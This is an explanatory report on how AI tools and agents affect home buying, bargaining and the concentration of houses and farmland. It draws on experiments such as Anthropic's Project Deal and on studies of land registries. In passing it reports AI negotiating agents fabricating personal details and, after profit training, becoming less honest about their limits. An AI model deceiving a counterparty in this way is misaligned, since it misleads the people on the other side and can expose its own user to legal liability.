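Surveys give very different figures for how many people use AI to buy a home, mostly because they ask different questions. GAAR's *AI Becomes Early Step in Homebuying Journey* reports that one in five prospective buyers and homeowners had used it for home-buying research, as had nearly a third of Generation Z. Realtor.com asked 1,000 people with a recent or planned sale or purchase whether AI tools were a source of market information, and 82% said yes, according to The Real Deal's *AI rises as an expert source for real estate market insights* (2025). Someone who had asked a chatbot a single question about mortgage rates might count as a yes in the second survey.

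People mostly mention using AI for financial tasks. *Americans are turning to AI to survive a brutal housing market* (LaForge, 2026) describes a LendingTree survey in which 28% would use AI to estimate a home's value, 24% to work out what they can afford, 24% to find help with a deposit, and only 7% to help negotiate an offer. Yet 37% said they would let AI handle a purchase with minimal human involvement. *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (Han, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in other surveys, where 53% would buy without direct human involvement but only 25% would feel very comfortable completing the deal alone. Answers about an imaginary purchase are a poor guide to what people would actually do, and for now AI seems to help households prepare more than it helps them bargain.

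Households that hire an estate agent may get some of the benefit of AI indirectly, since 92% of agents told the National Association of Realtors that they use it or plan to. Brokers warned Han that AI-written repair lists and suggested prices can miss local labour costs and customs.

LaForge also retells the story of Robert Levine, who sold a house in Florida with ChatGPT's help for $100,000 more than agents had said it was worth. The chatbot suggested improvements and scheduled viewings, but the agents may have guessed low. Malik and Manzoor note that an agent has a reason to undervalue a house, because a cheaper one takes less work to sell.

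### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when people also let AI do the bargaining. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person then got an agent with those instructions. The agents advertised items, made offers and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in once trading began.

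Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead of Opus. Because the assignment was random, people with Opus did not systematically have better things to sell or more skill at instructing an agent. Only one version, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and Anthropic didn't reveal which until participants had answered a survey about all four. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

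| Outcome | People with Opus, compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person | 0.1% |
| Price as a seller, same item | $2.68 more | 3% |
| Price as a buyer, same item | $2.45 less | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

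The median item cost $12 and the average was $20, so people using the stronger model gained roughly 12% or 13% of the average price, whether they were buying or selling. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, this comparison could easily miss a modest preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence. These participants had also seen the results of all four markets, whereas someone who sold the bicycle for $38 in an ordinary market would never learn about the $65 price.

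Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the gap was about $1 and could have been due to chance. One agent mistakenly bought its owner a snowboard he already had, and another invented a story about moving into a new home. Inventing details would be more serious if an agent were describing the condition of a roof.

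The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading things they could do without with colleagues they would see the next day. Opus agents may also have been better at picking which deals to pursue, which Anthropic says could make the price gap look larger than it is. Both models date from late 2025 and Anthropic has released stronger ones since, so the gap between a cheap model and an expensive one has probably changed. The experiment is good evidence that a capability gap, where one side has a stronger AI system than the other, can cost people money without their noticing, but it is weak evidence of how much.

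### Laboratory tests of AI bargaining

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models bargained over 100 products, including property, cars and electronics. The buyer's model had a budget, and the seller's model knew the wholesale cost. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the test, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bought from itself. When weaker models sold to it, they got 7% to 14% less. Across six sizes of one company's model, larger versions got steadily better deals as both buyers and sellers.

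The average payment in that comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties must have had the most influence on the percentages. But the comparison rests on only 39 cases, and an AI model had to guess each product's wholesale cost. Someone selling a family home has no wholesale cost, and a guess that was too low would have given weak sellers far more room to lower their price than a homeowner would have.

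Zhu and colleagues also found that one of the weakest models exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. AI agents acting for buyers often revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Even the stronger models bargained less when they had more to spend. If a family tells an assistant the full amount of its mortgage approval, the assistant may be more likely to spend that much.

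*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on negotiating the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People who had played the same game typically settled at $230,000. Two of OpenAI's small models, playing both sides, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 between the two limits. When selling, the models often revealed their minimum early, despite instructions not to. When the researchers put one side under time pressure or gave it a better alternative, the models mostly failed to adjust.

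Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but they tested only four small models from one company, and broader tests contradict their conclusion. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain against the same simulated opponent 1,800 times each. Twelve of them reached a deal more than 90% of the time when one was possible, but they won very different shares of the money at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%, GPT-5.5 61% and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52%. GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, won 19%, less than a fixed rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every step. A person whose agent won 52% would have seen it close nearly every deal and had no reason to suspect that another model would have won more.

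A large investor often knows more than the household it deals with. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five AI models bargained over rice, soap and other cheap goods. When the seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer could only guess at the seller's, the buyer won between 58% and 70% of the money at stake, although economic theory predicts that the better-informed side should take most of the gain. Buyers opened with tougher offers when they didn't know how little room the seller had, while well-informed sellers gave way too easily.

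When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its own profit, prices moved in its favour by a third to a half of the amount at stake. The model also became less honest about its limits. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most its untrained opponent should have paid. When both sides had the training, they made fewer deals and the total gain fell.

A model's strength may also matter less than which company made it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, analysed 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models wasted less of the possible gain, and the weakest group accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. But Alibaba's strongest model was the worst seller when it faced other companies' models. The split of the gain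 depended most on how patient each side's instructions said it was. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions hardly mattered, perhaps because Liang and Xu gave each agent an exact cost of delay and also told its opponent that number.

### From a $12 item to a house

An agent can only bargain over the range between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay:

price = seller's minimum + seller's share × (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

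cost of a weaker agent = difference in share won × size of the range

In Shah and colleagues' example, the range is $10,000. A buyer whose agent wins 69% of it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did against the simulated opponent, pays about $228,100. A buyer whose agent wins 52% pays about $229,800, which is $1,700, or 0.7%, more.

Applying the percentage saving from Project Deal to a house would give a very different answer. A saving of 12% on a $230,000 house is about $28,000, nearly three times the whole range between the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest, so the seller would refuse. Percentage savings are large for second-hand odds and ends because that range is often as wide as the price. A seller might accept $5 for a lamp that a colleague would buy for $25, and neither can look up what it is worth. A house has recent sales nearby, a free estimate and often a lender's appraisal, which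 bring the two limits closer together.

Competing bids shrink the bargaining range further. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $228,000, $232,000 and $235,000 for the same house. The price rises until the second-highest bidder drops out at about $232,000, however well the winner's agent argues, which leaves only $3,000 to bargain over. In a quiet market with one interested buyer, the full $10,000 is open to bargaining. Bargaining skill should therefore matter most where houses sell slowly, since in a crowded market the buyer who can pay the most usually wins.

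Before a legal settlement over how sellers and buyers pay agents, commissions for buyers' agents were generally between 2% and 3% of the price, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026). That is $4,600 to $6,900 on a $230,000 house, so an AI assistant that let a family do without its own agent could be worth more than one that bargained well. But the assistant would also have to do the agent's other work, some of which happens inside the house.

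The information available to an AI tool depends on disclosure rules. Some states, including Texas, do not require sale prices to be public. In the earlier draft by Fu, Jin and Liu, owners relied more on the Zestimate where sale prices were not public. Many states also require sellers to disclose known defects. An AI agent that misleads the other side, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe, could expose its owner to a lawsuit.

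### The case that cheap AI narrows the gap

Good AI models cost very little compared with a house. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, won 64% of the range, more than GPT-5.5 and five points less than the best model. On a $10,000 range, five points is about $500, so a household could pay for a month of the best model and still expect to gain more than it spent.

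AI could also save households time, which investors have more of. Malik and Manzoor cite a 2021 survey in which the average American buyer toured 15 homes and made offers on ten. An assistant could check each new listing against a family's needs and budget, estimate repairs from the photographs and draft an offer the same evening. The family would then lose fewer houses to companies such as Amherst, which made offers within 12 hours of a listing, although someone would still need to visit each house.

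The gains in poorer Pittsburgh neighbourhoods suggest that simple tools help most where people know least. First-time buyers, who have never priced or bid for a house, may gain more from an AI assistant than an investor with a dozen buying specialists would.

### The case that it widens the gap

On the $230,000 house, the differences researchers have attributed to AI bargaining are mostly smaller than the advantage of paying cash, and a better AI agent does not increase the buyer's deposit.

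| Advantage | Estimate from | Worth on a $230,000 house |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that wins 69% of a $10,000 range instead of 52% | Zhang and colleagues | $1,700 |
| A strong AI buyer instead of a weak one | Zhu and colleagues | $2,500 to $4,800 |
| Doing without a human buyer's agent | Consumer Federation of America | $4,600 to $6,900 |
| Paying cash, lower estimate | Han and Hong | $4,600 to $9,000 |
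| Paying cash, higher estimate | Reher and Valkanov | About $27,000 |

The commission saving is the only AI-related benefit that could match the lower estimate of the advantage of paying cash. But if every household saved on commission, families would use part of the money to outbid each other, and that part would go to sellers.

Large investors can also improve their agents in ways that a family can't. At Amherst's 2019 pace of about 1,000 purchases a month, with ten offers for each, a company would collect the outcomes of about 10,000 offers a month and could use them to train an agent to maximize profit. If the training results of Miceli-Barone and colleagues carried over to Shah and colleagues' house, the price could move by $3,500 to $4,700 of the $10,000 range in the investor's favor. That is an upper guess, because the trained agent's opponent was a small model without such training,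 and a family using a good commercial assistant should do better.

The results on whether people notice a weaker assistant may matter more than any of these sums. A capability gap caused by cost would be easy to close, since a family could rent the better model. But few people pay to replace an assistant that seems to be working. An investor buying 1,000 houses a year could try two AI agents on 500 houses each and keep the one that paid less. A family buying one house sees only one price, and would probably never find out that its free assistant had cost it $1,700.

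## Farmland and other land

Land is harder for an individual buyer to research than a house. Fields differ in soil and drainage, they seldom come up for sale, and in many countries nobody can look up who owns them. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a global review by the UN's food agency (FAO), ILC and CIRAD, found official documents of ownership or use rights for only about 35% of the world's land. Most estimates of concentration therefore measure how land is divided among farms, not among owners.

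### Farms and owners

The review estimates that 131 countries have 582 million farms on 2.9 billion hectares (a hectare is about 2.5 acres).

| Farms | Share of all farms | Share of farmland they work |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 2 hectares | 85% | 9% |
| 1,000 hectares or more | 0.1% | More than half |
| The largest 1% | 1% | More than 70% |

The figure for the largest 1% goes back to *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?* (Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini, 2021), which counted 608 million farms. Newer estimates are 26 million lower, but they use more recent data and a different method, as an FAO background paper explains, so the difference doesn't mean that 26 million farms disappeared.

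These shares partly reflect differences between countries. The average farm covers 0.8 hectares in eastern and south-eastern Asia, more than 200 in North America and 1,750 in Oceania. According to Thin Ink's *Who Owns The Farmland?*, nearly 80% of farms above 1,000 hectares are in Australia, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Argentina. The largest 10% of farms worldwide cover 89% of the land, but in the average country, the largest 10% of that country's farms cover 56%. The 56% figure is more useful here because a farmer in India does not compete for land with an Australian cattle station.

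Neither figure shows who owns the land. If one farmer rents ten fields from ten retired neighbours, the statistics show one large farm, although ten people own it. If a pension fund leases 50 farms to 50 families, they show 50 small farms but not their single owner. The difference matters in practice because tenants work at least 60% of the farmland in eight countries, including France and Germany, according to Trade Magazin's *FAO unveils new public tool based on agricultural census data*.

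Funds and companies can also gain control of land by buying shares in the company that owns it, which leaves the land register unchanged. In France, companies run 42% of farms and more than 67% of the farmed area, which official statistics long did not show. Worldwide, FAO, ILC and CIRAD report that investors have acquired 26.7 million hectares in large deals since 2000, or about 0.9% of the farmland in the 131 countries covered. Corporate and financial companies now account for about 70% of these deals, and pension funds have grown fastest. The total is rough because the data come from the Land Matrix, which compiles deals from media reports and researchers. The buying peaked around 2010, soon after food prices jumped and the financial crisis sent investors looking for new assets, suggesting that software played little part.

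### American farmland

The United States had 1.87 million farms on 874 million acres in 2025, according to Farm Policy News' *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (2026). The average farm had grown from 444 acres in 2018 to 469. But farms can grow without the number of landowners falling, because farmers can rent land. The US Department of Agriculture's survey *Farmland Ownership and Tenure* (2026) found that 2.1 million landlords rented out 348 million acres in 2024, about 40% of the country's farmland. There were more landlords than farms, and they rented out an average of 166 acres each.

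No official figure covers investment funds alone. The closest survey category combines companies that no family owns with other unclassified owners. These owners rented out 15.9 million acres, or 1.8% of all farmland. There are about 61,000 of them, averaging 260 acres each, so most cannot be large funds. But the category leaves out land that a fund farms itself.

Foreign ownership is a poor measure of concentration because it reflects owners' nationality, not the size of their holdings. *Characterizing Foreign Investment in U.S. Agricultural Land, 2022* (Miller, Winters-Michaud and Isa, 2026) reports that foreigners owned 2.3% of private agricultural land in 2022 and leased another 1.1%. Just over two-thirds of the land they owned was forest.

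Funds could not change these shares quickly, because little land comes up for sale. Owners told the USDA that they expected to sell 22.8 million acres to people outside the family over five years, or about 0.5% of farmland a year. They planned to leave 135 million acres in their wills. A speaker at a Chicago Fed conference on farming put investors' share of purchases in Illinois at about 35%, with local farmers still buying most of the land. If investors bought the same share nationwide, they would gain less than 1% of farmland in five years, even if they sold none.

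Rents are also low compared with prices. The landlords in the survey received $34.1 billion on land and buildings worth about $1.66 trillion, a yield of 2.1% before taxes and upkeep. Amherst wanted between 5% and 6% on its houses after expenses. The speaker in Chicago said that institutional investors in farmland want 3.5%, or at least 3%. An investor who needed 3% from rent alone could pay only about two-thirds of the average value. Those who pay market prices presumably expect land values to keep rising, as they did by 47% between 2014 and 2024.

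Many farmers don't need a financial return from their land, so they can outbid an investor, as families buying a home can. In an August 2026 survey reported by farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication, 45% of respondents gave family or sentimental reasons as their main motive for owning farmland.

### What software can tell a buyer about a field

The usual way to value a field resembles the calculation for a rented house:

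value = (acres × yearly net rent per acre) ÷ required yield

A program can take a parcel's boundaries, owner and past sales from county tax records, and aerial or satellite photographs show how much of the parcel is farmed. *Farmland Extent and Visible Boundary Mapping from 1 m NAIP Imagery* (2026) uses free government photographs in which each pixel covers a metre of ground. A neural network marks the farmland pixels, and a second model sharpens the field outlines. The rent is harder to estimate because it depends on what the soil will grow. *Machine Learning Models for Soil Parameter Prediction* (2025) estimates soil properties from satellite, weather, clay and yield data.

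Suppose an 80-acre field is for sale in a county where such land brings in $250 an acre a year after costs. At a required yield of 3%, it looks worth about $667,000. But satellite images from several springs show that 12 of the acres stay under water until May, and the program halves the rent on those. The income falls from $20,000 to $18,500 and the value to about $617,000, so the program keeps the buyer from overpaying by about $50,000.

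A neighbouring farmer who has watched a field flood for 20 years already knows it is wet, so software that identifies wet fields does more to reduce an outsider's disadvantage than to give the outsider an edge over local buyers. It could still affect who owns land, because a distant fund that cannot tell a wet field from a dry one may decide not to bid. In housing, digitised records drew algorithmic investors into US counties where they had bought almost nothing before.

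Building plots depend on a different calculation:

value of plot = price of the finished houses − cost of building them, including the builder's profit

If a plot has room for 10 houses that will each sell for $300,000 and cost $240,000 to build, it is worth $600,000. If planning rules allow 12, it is worth $720,000. An owner who has never read the rules might accept the lower figure, but a developer's program could check the rules for every plot in a city. In New Zealand, wind farm developers have already used digital boundary and ownership records to find sites faster, according to Davies and Chattapadhyay's *Open Data and Land Ownership* (2019).

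Images and methods for this work are cheap. The field-mapping project published its code and training data, and its researchers had no specific funding. Ownership records cost more. In South Africa, anyone can browse a map of property boundaries for free, but detailed data carry a fee for every 100 or 200 parcels. In the United Kingdom, people pay for information on each title, although a list of land owned by companies and public bodies is free. These fees hardly matter to a farmer looking up six neighbouring fields, but they do to a smallholders' association that wants to know who is buying up a district. An investor can spread them over many purchases.

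Lenders and investors can also follow Farmer Mac's *Farmland Price Index*, which uses sales data from AcreValue, a farmland valuation service. An index of this kind shows general trends in land prices but gives a buyer little information about any one field.

None of this shows that software has changed who owns farmland. Raymond compared housing in places where buyers' programs could read property records with housing in similar places where they could not, but no study has done the same for farmland. The closest evidence is about land records.

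### The Bhoomi study

In the Indian state of Karnataka, around 9,000 village accountants used to keep land records on paper. A state programme named Bhoomi, which means "land", computerised 20 million records of land belonging to 6.7 million farmers. Chawla, an official who led the programme, presents it in *Bhoomi* as a way to open the records to farmers and take discretion away from local officials.

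*Bhoomi*, a study of the same name by Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and colleagues (2007), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Working as ethnographers, they closely observed how people dealt with land and officials in the districts around Bangalore, the state capital, and found that bribes increased and land transactions took much longer. The programme had moved both the records and the decisions about them from the village to the district. Very large buyers used this to acquire vast amounts of land while the market was booming.

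Later work by two members of the team suggests how that might happen. According to a summary by LSE (2013), large developers wanted adjoining plots with clean titles, and local groups resisted them with claims based mostly on local government records. Such claims lose much of their force if a distant office recognises only a single registered owner.

An ethnography is well suited to showing how large buyers bypassed the villages, but it can't show how much land they would have bought anyway. Bangalore was growing fast, and developers with money and connections had also been able to influence paper records.

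The study became famous through a 2010 summary by Michael Gurstein, a researcher on how communities use computers. *No good deed goes unpunished* (2010) reproduces the passage. In Gurstein's version, the main problem was access to the data. Well-off people and companies used the new records to brief surveyors and lawyers, challenge titles, exploit mistakes in documents and choose targets for bribery, in effect searching by hand for vulnerable owners.

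The online-learning researcher Stephen Downes replied that paper records can't have been helping the poor either, since the less open the data are, the richer a person must be to benefit from them. Davies and Chattapadhyay argue that the main problem was how the state digitised the records. It ignored traditional uses of land, recorded only a limited class of documented rights and centralised power over decisions. They treat open access where few people could use the data as a secondary problem. This reading fits the 2007 study better than Gurstein's does, because Benjamin and colleagues also blamed centralisation.

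Bhoomi also helped some poor families. India TV reported that a group of migrant stoneworkers looked up land that a powerful landlord had taken from their ancestors, and that one of them used the records in a fight to get it back. Chawla conceded in the same report that buyers could still bribe the officials who processed sales and the witnesses who identified sellers. A Communist politician called it "wonderful software" that gave very limited help, since criminals could pressure whoever typed in the records.

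### Digital registries elsewhere

Pakistan's Punjab province provides a stronger test. About 8,000 local officials there kept paper records for 20 million landowners, and 82% of farm households in one survey said they had paid a bribe for a land record service. Between 2011 and 2015 the province moved the records to computerised centres, one district after another. *Digitization and Development* (Beg 2021) used the staggered timing much as Raymond did with US counties.

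Beg found no significant effect on who owned land or how much of it people bought and sold. Owners became more likely to rent their land out, especially poorer owners, who may have feared before that a tenant would claim the field. Many of these families moved into other work, often their own business. The remaining farmers rented more land and ran larger farms. Farming therefore became somewhat more concentrated without a change in ownership. Worldwide farm statistics would record this as growing land inequality.

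Punjab's centres, like Bhoomi, moved land records further from the villages, but large buyers don't appear to have gained. One likely reason is that Beg studied farming districts, where land is valued for its crops, while the fields around Bangalore were worth far more to developers than to the people farming them. Better records probably matter most to large buyers where they already have a strong reason to buy.

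The same reform increased women's land ownership. Officials had often helped families leave daughters out of an inheritance, and the new system required biometric checks when land passed to heirs. Women whose fathers died after the change were 8.7 percentage points more likely to have inherited land and kept it, from a baseline of 12.9%, according to the International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women’s property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities*. Some families seem to have looked for ways around the reform. Daughters in landowning families married earlier and attended school less, and fewer young women obtained the identity card they need to appear as heirs.

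Digitisation can also take land away from smallholders by mistake, and they are less able than wealthier owners to hire a lawyer to correct the records. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2026 that Adivasi (indigenous) families in the Indian state of Jharkhand had found that their holdings had been reduced in the online records without notice or consent. One farmer requested a correction in 2023 and 2024 and was still waiting in January 2025.

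### Heirs who share one title

Some American landowners are easy to dislodge because of how they hold their land. If a landowner dies without a will, or the family never takes the will through court, the heirs may each own a fraction of the whole property without any of them owning a particular part. This arrangement, called heirs' property, makes land hard to mortgage, sell or improve. Farmland Access Legal Toolkit's *Heirs’ Property* cites a national estimate of about 444,000 such parcels covering 9.2 million acres, worth about $41 billion. In 1980 the Emergency Land Fund estimated that 41% of Black-owned land in the Black Belt, a farming region of the South, was heirs' property.

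Any heir can sell their share to a stranger, who can then ask a court to divide the property or sell all of it. Suppose ten cousins share a field worth $400,000. An investor buys one cousin's tenth for $20,000, half its value, and asks for a sale. The investor wins the field at a courthouse auction for $240,000 and gets a tenth of that back as a co-owner. In total it pays $236,000 plus legal costs, and the other nine cousins receive $24,000 each for shares worth $40,000. The investor needs a lawyer and cash on the day of the auction, but not valuation software.

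In New York City, the Center for NYC Neighborhoods (2026) found 164 likely heirs' property cases between April and October 2024 and flagged 23 as probably predatory. Commonly, a limited liability company bought one heir's share and then asked a court to order a sale.

A model law, the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act, gives the other heirs notice, an appraisal and the chance to buy out the co-owner who wants a sale, according to ALTA, the title insurers' association. If the court does order a sale, the property should go on the open market rather than to a courthouse auction. In the example, the nine cousins could pay the investor $40,000 for its share and keep the field. The investor would still double its money, so it would have some reason to try. The cousins would also have to raise the $40,000 and hire a lawyer. Nearly all of 15 attorneys interviewed in Georgia and Alabama for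 a 2021 study said that such families typically can't afford legal advice, the Center for Public Integrity reports.

Finding these families used to mean reading deeds in a courthouse. To measure the problem, Thomson and Bailey (2023) bought tax records for 11 states from the data company CoreLogic, with 207 pieces of information on each parcel. They wrote a script that excluded land owned by companies, churches, governments and trusts, then searched the rest for likely heirs' property. An investor could do the same, as could a legal aid group that wanted to warn the families first. There is no documented case of an investor doing this, but the companies in the New York cases must have had some way of finding their sellers.

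## Whether more capable AI would concentrate ownership further

Software that makes houses cheaper to run helps an investor every year, while software that finds an underpriced house helps only once, at purchase. Lower running costs raise the price an investor can offer for any house of that kind, so if AI took over more of a landlord's daily work, large landlords could end up with more homes without finding more bargains. AI could also raise the incomes of people who own shares and other capital, who could then buy more houses and land without using property software. Landlords' accounts give some evidence on running costs, but the argument about capital incomes rests almost entirely on economic models.

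### Why scattered houses cost more to run

Large investors mostly avoided houses before the financial crisis, partly because every repair and every viewing in a scattered portfolio begins with a drive. The labour cost of a repair is roughly:

cost of a visit = technician's daily cost × (repair time + driving time) ÷ length of the working day

Suppose a technician costs $320 for an eight-hour day and a typical repair takes an hour. In a block of flats, the technician does eight repairs a day at $40 each. If the repairs are in houses 40 minutes apart, the technician does fewer than five, at $67 each. A local owner with three houses can do the same repairs at the weekend and pay nobody. A company with houses therefore had higher costs than a company with flats and higher cash costs than small landlords, which helps explain why Redbrick Partners gave up after about 1,000 houses. Another reason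 for the lack of large owners before about 2010 is that companies had never had the chance to buy so many cheap houses at once.

Route-planning software might cut technicians' average drive from 40 minutes to 30, which would lower the cost of a visit to $60. Other software eliminates some trips. A tenant can send a photograph of the fault so that the technician brings the right part, and a lock that opens with a temporary code can let someone view an empty house without an employee present.

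Owning houses closer together can save more than planning better routes. With a 15-minute drive, a visit costs $50, or $17 less than at the start. But if a house needs six visits a year, the saving is only about $100 a year, which adds about $1,700 to the highest price a landlord who wants a 6% yield can pay. Large landlords also get discounts on materials and insurance.

### What landlords report about AI so far

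Invitation Homes, the largest owner, publishes figures on how much people use its technology, but they give little evidence of savings. Larridin's *Invitation Homes AI Adoption Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's summary of public information, reports that tenants submit 37% of repair requests through the company's app and that more than 40% of its houses have smart-home equipment. Scheduling software plans technicians' routes. After a trial, the company began deploying an AI leasing assistant from EliseAI across the business and planned to use it for renewals too. On a new mobile system, 28% more applicants finished their application in one session. Larridin found few financial results that the company attributed to AI, and none in its filings with the US securities regulator.

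The company's accounts don't show a saving either. Invitation Homes (2026) reported that the cost of operating and maintaining its properties rose by 7.2% in the last quarter of 2025, to $245 million, while revenue rose by 4.0%, to $685 million. Costs grew from about 34.7% of revenue to about 35.8%. In the first quarter of 2026, operating expenses on the houses it had held throughout the comparison were 5.7% higher than a year earlier. Fixed expenses rose by 2.8%. Controllable expenses rose by 12.1%, which Invitation Homes attributed mainly to the timing of some items in the previous year. Costs might have risen faster without AI, so these figures neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

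The same figures give a rough idea of how much AI could save. The two increases average 5.7% only if controllable expenses made up about 31% of total expenses. The rest are costs such as property tax and insurance, which a leasing assistant or a route planner hardly affects. A landlord with this mix would have to cut controllable expenses by nearly a third to reduce total expenses by a tenth.

### When cheaper management beats a family's offer

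The house in the earlier example rents for $24,000 a year and costs its landlord $9,600 to run, leaving $14,400. An investor who requires a 6% yield can therefore pay up to $240,000. A family that can pay $250,000 buys it for a little over $240,000. If AI cut the investor's running costs by a tenth, or $960, the income would rise to $15,360 and the investor could pay up to $15,360 ÷ 0.06 = $256,000. The investor would then buy the house for a little over $250,000.

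The saving changes who buys the house only because the investor's and the family's limits were close. A family that could pay $260,000 would still get the house, and one that could pay only $235,000 would have lost it even without the saving. AI of this kind would therefore shift houses to investors in the price range where investors and families can pay nearly the same amount, and it would have little effect in the expensive cities that large landlords already avoid.

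If AI cut only the controllable 31% of costs by a tenth, the landlord would save about $300 a year, which would raise the most it could bid to $245,000. A leasing assistant might also shorten the time a house stands empty. If it saved a week each time the tenant changed, and tenants changed every two years, the landlord would collect about $230 more a year and could bid another $3,800. Even with both savings, the landlord could pay just under $249,000, and the family would keep the house.

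Suppose, though, that the investor does get the full 10%. Several things then work against it.

If rival investors make the same saving, they bid the price up to about $256,000. The family still loses the house, but the seller gets the gain.

**Families' own savings.** A family with an AI assistant can compare insurance quotes, appeal its property tax and avoid paying for unnecessary repairs. Suppose the family would spend $6,000 a year running the house and also saves a tenth of that, or $50 a month. At a mortgage rate of 6.75% over 30 years, $50 a month pays for about $7,700 of extra borrowing. That raises the family's limit to $257,700, and the family wins again. This works only if the lender counts the saving, and a lender that looks only at income and existing debts may not.

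When an investor outbids a family for a house, the neighbourhood gains a rental, which can lower rents and so reduce what investors can pay. If rents fall by 2%, or $40 a month, the investor's annual income from a house drops to $14,880 and the most it can pay drops to $248,000, even with AI. In the earlier example of a neighbourhood with 200 rentals, each 1% increase in the number of rentals lowered rents by 0.3%. At that rate, about 13 extra rentals would be enough to let the family outbid the investor again. Market power would delay this where one landlord owns many of the houses.

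| Situation | Investor's limit | Family's limit | Buyer | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $240,000 | $250,000 | Family | $240,000 |
| AI cuts one investor's costs by a tenth | $256,000 | $250,000 | Investor | $250,000 |
| Rival investors make the same saving | $256,000 | $250,000 | One of the investors | $256,000 |
| The family also saves $50 a month | $256,000 | $257,700 | Family | $256,000 |
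| The family saves nothing, but rents fall by 2% | $248,000 | $250,000 | Family | $248,000 |

Falling rents are a real risk for landlords. Bloomberg's *Invitation Homes Shares Fall With Houses Sitting Vacant Longer* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that more rentals were competing on price in some markets and that houses would take longer to let. The company's average occupancy in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.9 percentage points lower than a year before. On the example house, that drop would reduce income by $216 a year and the highest bid by $3,600. The glut may have had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how quickly extra supply can cancel a saving of a few hundred dollars.

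Recent sales also suggest that the gap between what families and landlords would pay for a house is often much wider than $10,000. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Invitation Homes sold 483 houses for $206 million in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about $426,000 each, at capitalisation rates just above 4%. Many of the houses went to families. At a rate of 4.2%, a typical one would earn its landlord $17,900 a year, so an investor who required 6% could pay only about $298,000. Cutting running costs by a tenth would raise that by about $20,000, which is still more than $100,000 below the sale price. The company presumably sold the houses with the highest prices relative to their rents, so the gap should be smaller for the ones it kept.

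### Whether small landlords get the same savings

Small investors can also bid for the example house. Coven found that small landlords' costs per house tend to rise when they expand and have to hire a manager. If AI makes managers cheaper, a landlord with five houses could grow to fifteen without that jump in cost.

Ordinary property managers can already buy AI tools. Anderson (2026), in *Brokers Use AI to Scale Property Management Revenue*, an opinion article for estate agents, describes brokers who use AI to take on more property management while home sales are slow. The management software company AppFolio has linked its AI tools to Anthropic's Claude, according to HousingWire's *AppFolio launches connector for AI suite and Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). A small owner who hires a manager with such tools can get much of the benefit of a large landlord's software, just as an investor with a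 few hundred houses can already rent the programs that search for houses. The small owner still lacks a technician with 30 of the same landlord's other houses within a short drive, although a manager who looks after houses for many owners in one district could come close to providing this.

AI could therefore make letting houses cheaper for everyone without helping the largest companies most. In the United States, a law also now bars owners of 350 or more houses from buying others, with exceptions such as houses built for rent (Wolak 2026, *Single-family investor restrictions take effect under ROAD Act*).

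### When the owners of capital get richer

Suppose that AI lowers a family's wages by 10% but nobody's property software improves. The investor can still pay $240,000 for the example house. Before the wage cut, the family could pay $250,000, using a $25,000 deposit and a $225,000 mortgage. If the lender cuts the mortgage in proportion to wages, the family can pay only $227,500, so the investor gets the house without having become any better at running it.

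But landlords also depend on wages. If tenants' wages fall by 10% and rents fall by the same proportion, the investor's income drops from $14,400 to $12,000, because its running costs stay the same. The most it can bid falls to $200,000, so the family outbids it. A general fall in wages therefore hurts landlords of ordinary houses more than it hurts a family with some savings. Ownership would shift towards people with capital if they wanted the property for their own use, or if wages fell for would-be buyers while other tenants could still pay the old rent.

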